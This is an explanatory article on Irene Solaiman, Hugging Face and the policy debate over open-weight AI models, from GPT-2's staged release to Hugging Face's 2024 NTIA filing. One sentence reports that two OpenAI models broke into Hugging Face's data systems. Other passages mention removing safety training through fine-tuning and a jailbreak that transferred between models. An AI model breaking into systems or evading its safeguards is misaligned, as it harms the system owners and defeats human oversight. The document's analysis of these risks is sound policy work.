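# Irene Solaiman and Hugging Face on open-weight AI models

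## Who is Irene Solaiman, and what is at stake when model weights are released?

Irene Solaiman is an American AI policy researcher and the Chief Policy Officer of Hugging Face, which runs the main public platform for sharing AI models. Since 2019 she has repeatedly examined how much of an AI system its developer should release, to whom, and how fast. She argues that developers have a range of release options, each with its own benefits and risks, and that sorting models into "open" and "closed" hides most of those options. Much of the public debate, though, is about a single component, the model's weights.

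### What a download gives away

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. A training program starts with numbers that are close to random, compares the model's output with the output it should have given, adjusts the numbers slightly, and repeats this many times. The final numbers are stored in a file. To run the model, a person needs that file and a fairly short program. The largest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in 2019, has about 1.5 billion weights.

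A developer can keep the weights private and still let the public use the model through API access (an API is an interface through which one program calls another). The user sends a request to the developer's or a host's servers and gets an answer back, but can't download the weights. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Its developer may still keep the training data and code secret, and many do. A fully open model is one whose weights, training data, code and documentation are all public.

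Someone who holds the weights can run the model on their own or rented machines, even offline, with no log of their requests on anyone else's server. This takes hardware, usually Nvidia's graphics chips (Fortune, 2026), but a small model needs very little. In 2019, Hugging Face converted the smallest GPT-2 to run on iPhones. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) cites this as an example of where the technology was heading. The holder can also study the model's internal workings, keep using a version that the developer has retired, and fine-tune the model by training it further for a particular task or behaviour.

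Most of the worry is about fine-tuning. Three researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, working with OpenAI, put together four datasets of extremist material, fine-tuned GPT-2 on each, and found that its output fairly quickly became consistent with the ideology in question. GROVER, a system that could otherwise recognise much machine-written text, missed GPT-2's output far more often after fine-tuning than before. Some companies also sell fine-tuning through an API, where they can look at the training data, refuse the job or close the account, but nobody has that control over a person who has the model's weights.

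The developer also cannot take back weights once they are published. Microsoft was able to switch off its chatbot Tay after Twitter users goaded it into posting offensive messages, because Tay ran on Microsoft's machines. A developer who regrets publishing weights can delete the download page and put up a safer version, but every existing copy will keep working as before. Anyone with a copy can also easily make more. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service in 2022, planning to publish the weights later, but they leaked 12 days in, according to Solaiman's paper *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). In *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, asked the public whether there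 was any way to regain control over weights already in circulation, what it would cost and how reliable it would be. Nobody has yet shown a dependable way to do this for ordinary files on other people's computers.

Releasing model weights can be a good idea even though it is irreversible. For policy, the important comparison is between the marginal risk of open weights, meaning the risk they add beyond what closed models and other existing tools already allow, and the benefits to people who could not otherwise have built on the model. Both are hard to estimate before the release, and an estimate made afterwards comes too late to change the decision. Staged release was an attempt to get round this problem.

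### GPT-2 in four steps

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. The model could write coherent paragraphs, which was new enough that OpenAI worried it could be used for fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media. The company had trained four sizes of the model and at first published only the smallest, with 124 million parameters (roughly, weights). It released the 355-million version in May, along with sample outputs from all four sizes so that others could work on detecting them. The 774-million version followed in August and the full 1.5-billion version in November. Solaiman, then at OpenAI, was first author of the report that accompanied the last two releases, which lists its authors in descending order of contribution.

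A staged release puts a system out in steps, with time between them to study the risks. Since larger models generally write better, OpenAI could treat each smaller one as a trial run for the next and watch how people used it. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a survey of large general-purpose models, says the aim was to gain time to test for bias, prepare for misuse, and let society get used to the existence of such models. OpenAI also gave four universities and institutes early access to the larger versions, either under a non-commercial legal agreement or through a secure interface. This was an early, manual form of gating, in which a developer or host gives access only to people it has approved.

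The staged release did produce evidence. At Cornell University, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain showed readers the most readable of the fake news stories the model wrote. Readers found the stories from the 355-million-parameter model credible about 66% of the time. For the two larger models it was around 75%, statistically about the same as for real *New York Times* articles. In a follow-up without hand-picked stories, going from 774 million to 1.5 billion parameters made less difference than going from 355 million to 774 million. So by the autumn OpenAI had some reason to think the last release would not make fake news much more persuasive than the August release already had.

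A simple classifier distinguished GPT-2's text from human text with 88% accuracy for the smallest model and 74% for the largest, where guessing would score 50%. A stronger detector reached about 95% on the largest model, but accuracy varied with how the text was generated. Solaiman and colleagues expected text from bigger models to be harder to detect, and they declined to draw strong conclusions about automated detection.

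OpenAI's staff monitored websites and anonymous forums where disinformation and hate campaigns tend to start. They saw people talking about misusing GPT-2, but most had little technical understanding, and the talk had died down by mid-May. The staff found almost no one writing code for misuse. The report's conclusion, "minimal evidence of planned misuse", rests largely on this monitoring and applies to amateurs and people of moderate skill. States and serious criminal groups do not plan on public forums, a limitation acknowledged in the report.

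It is hard to say how much credit the staged release deserves. The absence of visible misuse is equally consistent with the view that nine months of preparation helped and the view that GPT-2 was never very dangerous. There was no second GPT-2, released all at once, to compare it with. Students at Brown University came close to providing one when they rebuilt a similar model and published it before OpenAI had finished, partly to show that it could be done. A student in Munich had planned to do the same but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Solaiman and colleagues accepted that secrecy would no longer work once OpenAI had described the method and published a small version. Holding back weights that others can recreate only delays their availability, for a period that depends on when others recreate and publish them.

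The report ended with the release of the full model and three requests to the field: better frameworks for weighing harms against benefits before publication, shared arrangements that let outsiders take part in risk analysis, and more communication between laboratories about upcoming publications. The second request came from OpenAI's experience of negotiating each sharing agreement at length, which left it thinking that no standard form would fit all cases. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* raises another problem with staged release in general. If the developer chooses who gets early access, a tester who reports unflattering results may fear losing it. The survey proposes that a neutral board choose the testers instead.

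### From OpenAI to Hugging Face

Solaiman has a bachelor's degree in international relations from the University of Maryland and a master's in public policy from Harvard's Kennedy School. According to Aspen Digital's short biography *Irene Solaiman*, she started and led OpenAI's research on bias and social impact and also led its public policy. That work led to a paper on adapting the behaviour of GPT-3, GPT-2's successor. The NeurIPS machine-learning conference selected the paper for a spotlight in 2021. She next built AI policy at the property company Zillow, according to FWD50's *Irene Solaiman (she/her)*, and then moved to Hugging Face.

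Irene Solaiman became Hugging Face's Head of Global Policy in 2022 and has been its Chief Policy Officer since 2025, according to her Wikipedia article as of March 2026. Wikipedia is a weak source for a job title, but earlier biographies are consistent with this sequence.

Solaiman's research and Hugging Face's lobbying overlap but are not the same. Her Hugging Face profile, *Irene Solaiman*, lists her papers alongside posts introducing the company's submissions to the US government. Other people speak for the company too. Its list of policy materials includes 2023 congressional testimony by its chief executive, Clément Delangue, and a Senate statement by its chief ethics scientist, Margaret Mitchell. A company filing is evidence of what Hugging Face wanted from the government at the time, but it may not match what Solaiman has argued under her own name.

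### What Hugging Face does, and who is buying it

Three French entrepreneurs founded Hugging Face in New York in 2016. In 2019 it was a small language-technology company, and Solaiman and colleagues noted that it had chosen not to publish some of its internal models. By September 2026 it had more than 18 million users, who shared over 3 million models, 500,000 datasets and a million applications, according to Huang (2026) in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*.

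Hugging Face is mainly a hosting platform. Developers upload model weights, and others download them or try the model in a browser through a feature called Spaces. A model's owner can gate it, so that users must request access and accept conditions before downloading it. But anyone who has downloaded the weights can pass them on. The platform also encourages developers to publish model cards, which explain what a model is for, how its makers trained it and where it is likely to fail. OpenAI published one for GPT-2.

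Hugging Face's record on moderation is mixed. It has a content policy and can remove content that breaks it. But in a letter to the company dated 30 July, published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress, the writer cited tests by the watchdog AI Forensics, which *WIRED* had reported. In those tests, seven of nine highly ranked image-editing Spaces readily undressed a clothed woman in a photograph. This is awkward for the company because Spaces run in the browser through its own site, so it can switch them off, unlike downloaded models. Weak moderation of Spaces therefore can't be blamed on open weights.

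All this gives Hugging Face practical knowledge that few participants in the debate have. Its staff see what people upload, which conditions users tolerate, and what people complain about. The company has also been affected by a failure at a closed laboratory. In July 2026, OpenAI said that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face's data-processing systems (Taha, 2026, *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face in $12.93 billion deal*).

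Hugging Face also has a financial interest. It sells paid hosting to developers, and a rule that reduced the number of downloadable models would hurt its business. That is a reason to check its arguments against evidence from people who gain nothing either way, but not to dismiss them, since companies that depend on selling API access have the opposite interest.

On 3 September 2026 Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, which will raise the stakes of releasing model weights. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn*, puts the price at about 86 times revenue, which implies revenue of about $150 million. Nvidia may be willing to pay that much because it wants open weights to flourish. Jed Ellerbroek, a portfolio manager quoted in Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal*, estimates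 that seven companies supply about 70% of Nvidia's revenue. If open models bring more competition and lower prices to the businesses built on top of the chips, Nvidia gains customers and a larger share of the profit.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has promised that the platform will stay open to every model builder and will not require Nvidia hardware. Delangue has said that he, his co-founders and the staff will stay. Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, cites a 28 October Reuters report that the US Justice Department was asking whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI, and whether Nvidia could use it to hurt rivals.

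The deal had not closed by 4 December 2026. Huang lost his post on 12 November and was back in it by 1 December, and Delangue said the upheaval had not derailed the plan, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026). The companies still aim to close the deal in the first half of 2027, if regulators approve.

### The 2023 executive order

The US government formally took up open weights on 30 October 2023, when President Joe Biden signed an executive order on "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy" AI. It directed the Secretary of Commerce, acting through the NTIA, to consult the public and report to the president on the risks and benefits of publishing the weights of dual-use foundation models, and on what policy should follow. The order defined such a model, roughly, as a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that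 performs well, or that someone could easily modify to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety. GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters, far too few to meet that definition.

The NTIA opened its consultation on open-weight models on 21 February 2024 and took comments until 27 March. The agency observed that "openness" had no agreed definition and came in gradients, which is close to how Solaiman had framed it the year before. It also asked how hosting services, such as Hugging Face, should affect the availability of these models, and whether they should host models that fail to meet safety standards. Hugging Face filed comments, so it was answering a question about its own future obligations.

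President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. The order had asked for a study of open weights but had not banned their release, so revoking it did not change US developers' freedom to release them.

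## Why does she call openness a gradient, and what did she add in 2025?

In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), which she wrote alone with funding from Hugging Face, Solaiman looked at how developers had released generative AI systems between 2018 and 2022 and sorted the releases into six levels of access. She calls this a gradient because each step towards openness generally gives outsiders more to work with and leaves the developer with less control. Under a rule with only two categories, "open" and "closed", a public chatbot and a secret laboratory model would both count as closed, because outsiders can't download either.

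### Six levels of access

An AI system has more parts than its weights. Solaiman puts them in three overlapping groups:

- the model itself, meaning the weights and any way of querying, adapting or examining it
- material for analysing risks, such as the training data, records of how the developer collected it, and the results of the developer's own tests
- material for replicating the model, such as the training code, the settings, and a technical paper describing the process

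The groups overlap because Solaiman lists training data under risk analysis, but rebuilding exactly the same model also requires its original training data. Developers may withhold training data because of privacy or consent problems, while training code is more often a trade secret. She considers the replication material high-risk because people can repurpose it to build harmful systems.

Her six levels combine these components with the ways a developer can offer access to the model:

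| Level | What outsiders get | Example | Control the developer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or an announcement with chosen samples | DeepMind's language model Gopher | All of it |
| Staged | Successive versions, with pauses for research | GPT-2 | The option to delay the next stage |
| Hosted | A chat box or another fixed interface | The image generator Midjourney | Filters, usage limits, logs, account bans |
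| API | Requests from their own programs, sometimes fine-tuning | GPT-3 at its launch | The same, plus checks on fine-tuning |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other component | Meta's language model OPT-175B | Approval before download, and a licence |
| Fully open | Weights, training data, code and documentation | EleutherAI's language model GPT-J | A licence |

The difference between a hosted model and an API matters mostly to researchers. Someone using a chat box can do little more than read the answers. With an API, researchers can run thousands of tests automatically and sometimes learn things the developer has not disclosed. EleutherAI, a volunteer research collective, built a testing tool that people used to work out the sizes of the GPT-3 models behind OpenAI's API.

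The levels aren't strictly ordered by openness. Staged release is a schedule that can end at any of the other levels. GPT-2 ended up fully downloadable, but the gradient puts it next to the fully closed systems because Solaiman classified each system by its original release method. Developers can also gate access at several levels by vetting the users of a hosted, API or downloadable model. Only a fully open system rules this out by definition. She considers gating unreliable for downloads, but still worth having as a barrier.

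### The trade-off, and which safeguards survive a download

Solaiman argues for moving towards openness partly because more access lets more people audit a system, including people who know about harms that its developer never considered. She also argues that it weakens the dominance of the few companies with enough data, computing power and customers to build large systems. She points out that these companies are mostly in Western countries, but their products spread their values worldwide. However, more access also makes it harder for the developer to detect and stop misuse.

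Neither end of the gradient delivers everything its supporters want. Attackers have extracted training data from models they could only query, so keeping the weights private does not remove every risk. Publishing a huge dataset does not ensure that people can audit it, because few tools exist for examining data on that scale. Solaiman also does not say how dangerous a model must be before its developer should keep the weights private.

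Many of the safeguards she reviews work only while somebody else runs the model for the user. Rate limiting is the simplest example. The server limits each account to an allowance of requests, which refills over time, and rejects any requests beyond it. A person running downloaded weights doesn't go through such a server. Logging what users type, looking for patterns of extremist use and banning accounts also require a host.

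Developers can include a content filter with a downloadable model, but users can switch it off. Even when left on, Stable Diffusion's filter blocked mainly sexual images and let through violence and gore, so its makers had in effect decided for everyone which of these was unsafe. Watermarks, hidden marks that identify a model's output, might in principle last longer, but when Solaiman wrote, nobody had deployed them at scale for large generative systems.

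Licences still apply after someone downloads a model, but they are hard to enforce. Stable Diffusion and BLOOM, a language model built by more than 1,000 researchers, both carry a Responsible AI License, which forbids certain uses. The owner has to find out about a violation and pay for legal action, but mostly can't see what people do with a model on their own machines.

Documentation can be used at every level of openness. Google published a model card for its language model PaLM while keeping the model closed, and Meta published a datasheet, a structured description of the training data, with OPT-175B. Documentation informs people about a risk but doesn't prevent it, so it can't replace a rate limit or a ban. Solaiman advises combining safeguards and having them ready at release. The timing matters more for downloadable models than she makes explicit, because a safeguard added later won't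 reach copies people have already downloaded.

### Available is not the same as accessible

The 2023 framework describes what a developer releases, but not whether people can use it. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) therefore distinguish availability (whether a developer has released a component) from accessibility (whether people can use it in practice).

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a research group concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, is one of the paper's seven authors. According to a footnote, authorship does not imply agreement with every part of the paper, so his name on it is not evidence that he supports publishing weights.

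Solaiman and colleagues break accessibility into three axes. Resourcing covers the hardware and money needed to run or adapt a component. Technical usability covers the interfaces, software tools and skills people need. Utility is whether the system is useful to a given person, such as by working in their language or accepting images. Improving any of these helps both honest and malicious users. For instance, better support for a less common language brings in new users, but the host may have few people who can monitor abuse in that language.

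Their comparison of four leading models from early 2025 includes Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta with 405 billion parameters. At its original precision, each parameter takes 16 bits, or two bytes, so the weights alone need 810 GB of memory. Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used for AI, has 80 GB. Ten chips hold only 800 GB, so loading the model takes 11.

The user also needs memory for a cache, which stores intermediate results so that the model doesn't have to compute them again for every new word. For the longest input Llama accepts, 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), the cache adds about 123 GB. That brings the total to 933 GB, which takes 12 chips. At roughly $25,000 each, the chips cost $300,000 before servers, electricity and staff.

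Storing each parameter in 8 bits instead of 16 makes the model cheaper to run because it halves the memory needed for the weights. Solaiman and colleagues put the minimum for this version at eight chips, or $200,000. A user could also rent chips. The lowest price on Hugging Face was $8.25 per chip per hour, or $1,584 a day for eight chips and about $578,000 for a year of continuous use. Renting suits a week's experiment but is much more expensive than buying for a permanent service.

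Meta let Americans with a Facebook or Instagram account use the 405-billion-parameter Llama in a chat window for free. So although anyone who met Meta's terms could download the model, the practical way for most people to use it was through a hosted service, as with a closed model. All these figures date from early 2025 or shortly before, and hardware and rental prices change quickly.

Open weights did not guarantee a low price through an API either. An outside host charged about $16 per million output tokens for Llama, slightly more than the $15 Anthropic charged for its closed Claude 3.5 Sonnet. DeepSeek v3, an open-weight Chinese model, cost $1.10, and OpenAI's closed GPT-4 cost $30. All four models could be fine-tuned, which can remove safety training even when the developer keeps the weights, and even when the user means no harm.

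### What the first paper had missed

Solaiman presented this work on 31 May 2025 in a talk, *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release*. She asked how many people in the room had used a language model through a text box, and then how many had hosted one. Far fewer had hosted one, even at an event about AI research.

She also said she had not thought through "broader integration" in her 2023 paper. Small open-weight models, such as DeepSeek's smaller ones, often end up in more products and services around the world than closed models do. She had come to see competition in AI as partly a race to supply the models that everyone else builds on, not only a race to make the most powerful one. Integration is another benefit for developers who release weights, and it makes a release harder to reverse because other people's products come to depend on it.

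Solaiman's example of the danger of accessibility was ChatGPT, a closed system. The man who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas on 1 January 2025 had used it while planning the attack. She attributes this to the easy interface, which lets people with no technical background use the model. The case shows that closed weights don't keep a model away from dangerous people, but not that ChatGPT gave the attacker anything he couldn't have found elsewhere. A hosted service also has at least a chance to notice such a user and keep a record.

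The distinction between availability and accessibility is useful, but less so as a reassurance about open weights. A $300,000 bill will stop a student and most small-time criminals, but not a government or a well-funded criminal group. The original developer also doesn't decide how accessible a model becomes after release, because one skilled person can put a simple interface on downloaded weights and offer it to thousands of unskilled people. Solaiman and colleagues give the example of apps built on image generators that make sexual images of people without their consent, which minors have used against other minors. The cost and difficulty of using a model can fall at any time after release, while the weights stay available.

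### Has openness spread power?

Download records allow a partial check on Solaiman's claim that openness spreads power. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) used Hugging Face's internal logs to follow 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads from June 2020 to August 2025. Solaiman is one of its nine authors and was a senior adviser.

Raw download counts are misleading because automated software keeps fetching old models that nobody is really using. The team counted at most one download per user per day. For many results, they also counted only downloads of models that were less than a year old at the time.

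Downloads did become less concentrated among large companies for a while. Companies' share fell from about 70% before 2022 to 37% in 2025, while the share of unaffiliated developers rose from 17% to 39%. Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40–60% before late 2022 and a marginal share by 2025. Their share fell even when adapted models are credited to the original developer, so hobbyists re-uploading Google's work under their own names don't fully explain the drop.

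The timing also supports Solaiman's argument. The change began after the release of Stable Diffusion, when thousands of people started making their own versions in particular artistic styles, which they could do because they had the weights. The study has no comparison group, so it can't show how much of the shift openness caused, but this mechanism is visible in the data.

The team measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all the market shares. The index is 1 if one developer has every download, and 0.1 if ten developers have a tenth each (10 × 0.1²). It had fallen for models, developers and countries, but began to rise again in 2025 as DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen models together took 14% of recent downloads.

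Downloads also remain concentrated in a few models. Hugging Face (2026), a spring report that Solaiman wrote with three colleagues, attributes 49.6% of all downloads to the 200 most popular models. This looks like a mistake, because Longpre and colleagues give the same percentage for 2,875 models, which they got by pooling the top 200 from each week over five years. Those 2,875 are still only about a third of one per cent of the models they studied.

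China's share depends heavily on the counting method. Longpre and colleagues put it at 17.1% for models created in the year to August 2025, just ahead of 15.8% for the United States. The spring report gives 41% for the past year, and The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* cites 44.2%, with 27.9% for the United States, from the same project as the December paper. One likely reason for the differences is that when a volunteer repackages a Qwen model, the download can count for either the volunteer or China. All three sources put China ahead, but their percentages mean little without the counting rules. *The ATOM Report* (2026), an outside study of open models, is not a fully independent check because its main data are Hugging Face's public counts.

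Qwen's position grew stronger in 2026. Hugging Face's summer report, as quoted by Constellation Research, counted 151,448 models derived from Qwen, against 82,506 for Google, with 180 to 210 new ones a day. According to Rai's *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (2026), Alibaba claims more than 300,000 derivatives and over 3 billion downloads in six months. Hugging Face's figures for 2026 were 418 million downloads for Google and 227 million for Meta. Alibaba's download total is self-reported, so it can't safely be compared directly with those two.

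This distribution of power differs from the American dominance that worried Solaiman in 2023, but a company whose models underlie so many others still has a good deal of influence. It decides which languages and abilities the next version will have, and whether to publish that version's weights. It can't withdraw weights it has already published, though, so people who build on them have some protection that API customers lack.

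David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West go further in *Why open AI systems are actually closed and why this matters* (2024). They accept that open systems allow some oversight and experimentation, but find that openness alone does not reduce the concentration of power in AI, and that large companies often use talk of openness to increase it. Some of the evidence in *Economies of Open Intelligence* is consistent with this. Longpre and colleagues cite research by Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue in which closed models had 80% of usage and 95% of revenue. A falling share of Hugging Face downloads may therefore be weak evidence about a company's power in the wider market. A version of the paper under review at a journal calls its subject "download-based concentration dynamics", which is more accurate than "economic power", the term used in the December version.

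Computing power is still the main obstacle, as Widder and his co-authors would expect. The average size of downloaded models grew from 827 million parameters in 2023 to 20.8 billion in 2025, but the median rose only from 326 million to 406 million, not much bigger than the second-smallest GPT-2 from 2019. Automated downloads inflate the numbers for small models, so the median probably understates the size of the models people deliberately choose to run.

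Meanwhile, the largest open models have become even harder to run. theCUBE Research cites an analysis in which each month's largest Chinese release had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion parameters in the first seven months of 2026. By the same calculation as for Llama, a model with 2.78 trillion parameters would need 70 H100 chips at 16 bits, which would cost $1.75 million at early-2025 prices. At 4 bits, it would still need 18 chips.

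Openness also helps auditors less than it did, because the training data for popular models is less often available. In 2022, 79.3% of downloads were of models whose training data was disclosed and available. By 2025 that had fallen to about 39%. By then, downloads of models with open weights but undisclosed data had overtaken those of truly open-source models for the first time. Developers were also gating more models and attaching more conditions.

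## What did Hugging Face tell the US government about open weights in 2024?

In March 2024, Hugging Face answered the NTIA's questions about open-weight models in a 20-page filing. Broadly, the company wanted the government to regulate AI systems by their purpose and how many people they reach, with similar rules whether or not the public can download the weights. The filing names no individual author and cites Solaiman's gradient paper only in a footnote on safeguards, so the position is the company's. The consultation drew 332 comments and led to the NTIA's report to the president, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), published that July.

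The company also questioned the consultation's terminology. It asked the agency to judge openness by at least three components: the datasets, the trained model, and the methods of training and deployment. It said "widely available" should account for who has access as well as how many people do. A gated model could therefore have broad access if it reached many kinds of independent researchers, even if few people held a copy. The company distinguished availability from accessibility a year before Solaiman and her co-authors developed the idea in *Beyond Release*.

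### The case for access

Hugging Face's fullest argument for open weights concerned evaluation. Researchers have to run a model on hardware they control to measure its energy use. They also test models for memorisation (whether a model can reproduce its training text), hidden bias, and contamination (whether the training data included the benchmark questions). For these tests they need the model's internal values or the raw probabilities it gives to each possible next word, and APIs don't consistently provide either.

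Local testing is also cheaper, which matters because designing a new test means running many variations of it. Hugging Face's own researchers developed their bias tests for image generators on models they could run themselves before trying them on commercial systems. An API provider may also replace the underlying model without notice or edit users' prompts automatically, so a researcher who gets a different answer a month later can't tell why.

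The company also said that incentives may lead developers to understate a model's harms, often without meaning to. They may choose flattering metrics, or publish scores for a different version from the one customers get.

These are good reasons to give independent researchers deeper access, but most of them don't require publishing the weights. A developer could give vetted researchers a fixed version of the model and its raw probabilities. The research organisation RAND told NTIA that such structured access could provide many of the benefits of open weights with less of the risk. However, the developer might then choose who examines its model, and Hugging Face wanted access for outsiders with no ties to the developer. Publishing the weights guarantees that independence, but also gives everyone else the same access.

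Security research on open models can also both help and harm. Hugging Face pointed out that researchers had used Meta's Llama 2 to develop a method for stealing part of a closed model, which exposed the weakness before anyone could exploit it at scale. But a jailbreak (a way of getting a model to ignore its restrictions) discovered on Llama 2 also worked on the closed models GPT-4 and Claude, according to a study NTIA cites.

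The economic argument is weaker. Hugging Face cited an estimate that open-source software is worth $8.8 trillion to its users, compared with a supply-side value of a little over $4 billion, roughly the cost of writing it once. The company concluded that investment in open technology pays off more than 1,000 times over. But those totals are for ordinary software and don't measure the return on releasing one more AI model. NTIA expected open weights to help businesses that build on existing models, but not to change competition much among the companies that train the most advanced ones. It also warned that open weights could make the market look more diverse than it is.

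### When do open weights add risk?

Hugging Face set out conditions for comparing open weights with an API. Any model, open or closed, makes a security threat worse when:

- it gives attackers a new way to attack
- it lowers the overall cost of an attack
- the attackers could not build a suitable model themselves

Open weights can be riskier than an API when these further conditions also hold:

- the attack needs fine-tuning that the API doesn't offer
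- software can easily recognise the malicious content
- the API's safeguards stand up to basic evasion, such as jailbreaking

Good safeguards on closed models are a condition for marginal risk because that risk depends on what an attacker gains by having the weights. If the API's filter can't distinguish malware from legitimate software, or anyone can get past it with a clever prompt, the attacker might as well use the API. So an open model's marginal risk can rise without any change to the model, because closed developers have improved their safeguards. The company didn't draw this conclusion, but it means an assessment of marginal risk can go out of date quickly.

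The conditions are too strict as a checklist. A filter that an expert can evade may still stop most amateurs, who would face no filter with downloaded weights. The list also omits what a host can do during an attack. OpenAI told NTIA that it and Microsoft had disrupted several state-linked groups using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 for cyber operations, and that this would have been impossible if the groups had run the models on their own hardware. The agency replied, in effect, that the case also suggests attackers may use closed models even when open ones are available.

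The OpenAI case also counts against Hugging Face's claim that states don't need open-weight models because they would probably prefer to build their own, since the groups in that case were using someone else's models. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told the agency that leading Chinese laboratories had used the design and training process of Meta's Llama models to train their own models to a similar level. This is evidence that published models help foreign developers, but not that they gave any country a military ability it would otherwise have lacked.

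Hugging Face judged the most serious and pressing risk of new foundation models to be non-consensual intimate imagery, which means sexual images of real people made or shared without their consent. Its criteria included the effect of openness, along with novelty, scale and severity, so the company was in effect conceding that openness makes this harm worse. It was less sure that openness worsens the harm from cloned voices, because hosted services can do as much damage. A closed model produced the fake recording of President Biden that discouraged people from voting in New Hampshire's primary in January 2024.

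NTIA agreed about images, concluding that open models had increased the risk of both non-consensual intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material beyond that of closed models and older tools. Adapting an open image model is much easier than building one, and nobody limits how many pictures its users make. Closed models have been misused too. The fake sexual images of Taylor Swift that spread in early 2024 were made with one.

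Most of the models responsible were too small to count as dual-use foundation models, the consultation's official subject. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 860 million parameters, less than a tenth of the 10 billion that NTIA treated as the minimum. A rule limited to dual-use models would therefore have missed the harm with the clearest evidence. Hugging Face had made much the same point, adding that organisations with moderate resources could easily train such models from scratch.

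The company also argued that openness helps reduce this harm, because outsiders can search the training data for its causes. Some evidence supports this. Researchers at Stanford found child abuse images in the data used to train Stable Diffusion 1.5, which they could do only because the dataset was public. But they reported the finding in December 2023, more than a year after the model's release.

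### Safeguards in proportion to use

Hugging Face proposed safeguards that begin before a model is released. One is "safety by design," which means dealing with a danger while building the model instead of filtering its output later. For example, the developers of StarCoder 2, a model that writes computer code, removed known malware from its training data to make the model harder to fine-tune for writing malware. Hugging Face also suggested limiting access to datasets of harmful material, since people need such data to fine-tune a model for harm.

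These measures add work for an attacker but may not last. NTIA cites a study in which researchers removed the safety training from a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 for under $200, without making it less capable. Leaving dangerous material out of the original training data should be harder to undo, but that isn't permanent either. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security gave the example of Evo, a model trained on DNA. Less than a month after its release, someone fine-tuned it on the protein shells of a class of viruses that infect humans.

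Other safeguards depend on the platform. Hugging Face offers gating, which it described as a convenient balance between easy access for legitimate researchers and limited release. It requires documentation for any model or dataset with more than 10,000 downloads and encourages it for the rest. This rule is easy to apply, but the weights may be on thousands of machines before it takes effect.

The company compared models built specifically for harm, such as harassment, to malware, and said it removes models that break its policies. It had acted to limit the use of GPT-4chan, a model whose training made it produce harassing text, and of models that imitate a person's voice or likeness without consent. But developers can release models without a platform, as the French company Mistral AI did with Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central host. GitHub, a code-sharing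 platform, told the agency that even public files are obscure by default and depend on platforms to spread. So removal is likely to stop more casual users than determined ones.

The NTIA had also asked about the executive order's threshold of 10^26 operations, a count of all the arithmetic used to train a model. Hugging Face replied that no single measure reliably shows what a model can do, and that any such threshold will shift with time and incentives. The NTIA gave the example of Llama 3 8B, which Meta released after the order and which beat Llama 2 70B on several benchmarks with about a ninth of the parameters. That example compares size, not operations, but the agency expected better algorithms and hardware to make any numerical measure outdated.

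NTIA still saw compute as a useful first filter for finding models that deserve a closer look, which would then consider factors such as training data, versatility and tested abilities. This seems better than relying on compute alone or ignoring it. A developer knows its computing budget before training starts, when there is no finished model to test.

Hugging Face recommended starting with voluntary reporting instead of a single threshold. Developers would disclose which repeatable evaluations they had run across a range of risks. Mandatory requirements would then depend on the use and the type of deployment. All commercial products would face strong transparency requirements. Models that need a lot of cloud computing because of their size or number of users would get extra scrutiny, including cybersecurity audits.

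Voluntary reporting fits badly with the company's own argument about evaluation. If developers tend to understate harms, those with the most to hide are the least likely to volunteer. Voluntary reporting makes more sense as a first step than as a lasting system. The plan also suited Hugging Face, because most of the burden would fall on large commercial services and little on the people who upload models to its platform. That split is reasonable in one respect, since a flaw in a product with millions of users affects more people than a flaw in a research model with a few dozen. But the number of users is a poor guide to the risk of rare and severe misuse, because a single user may be enough to cause it.

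### What Solaiman told the House of Lords

Solaiman had discussed some of these points four months earlier, on 8 November 2023, when she gave evidence to a House of Lords inquiry into large language models. The Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) records her testimony. She spoke for Hugging Face as its head of global policy, but in her own words.

Solaiman told the committee that "open source" had no specific definition for language models, referred it to her gradient, and said that disclosure mattered most in openness. She also separated openness from access, an early version of the distinction in *Beyond Release*. When a member asked whether each side's arguments were simply self-serving, she said that regulators should be somewhat sceptical of what they hear from industry, and noted that she was from industry herself.

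Lord Hall asked whether safety tests before release should be mandatory for some models. Solaiman said risk assessments before deployment were necessary, but didn't say whether the law should require them. She added that some effects, such as those on jobs, only become clear once a system is in use. She also said that no single organisation has all the expertise to assess a system, so outside auditors have to be involved. In its 2024 filing, Hugging Face put the same emphasis on outside experts and expressed the same doubts about existing tests. It was more specific about regulation, and its preference for voluntary reporting went no further than her evidence.

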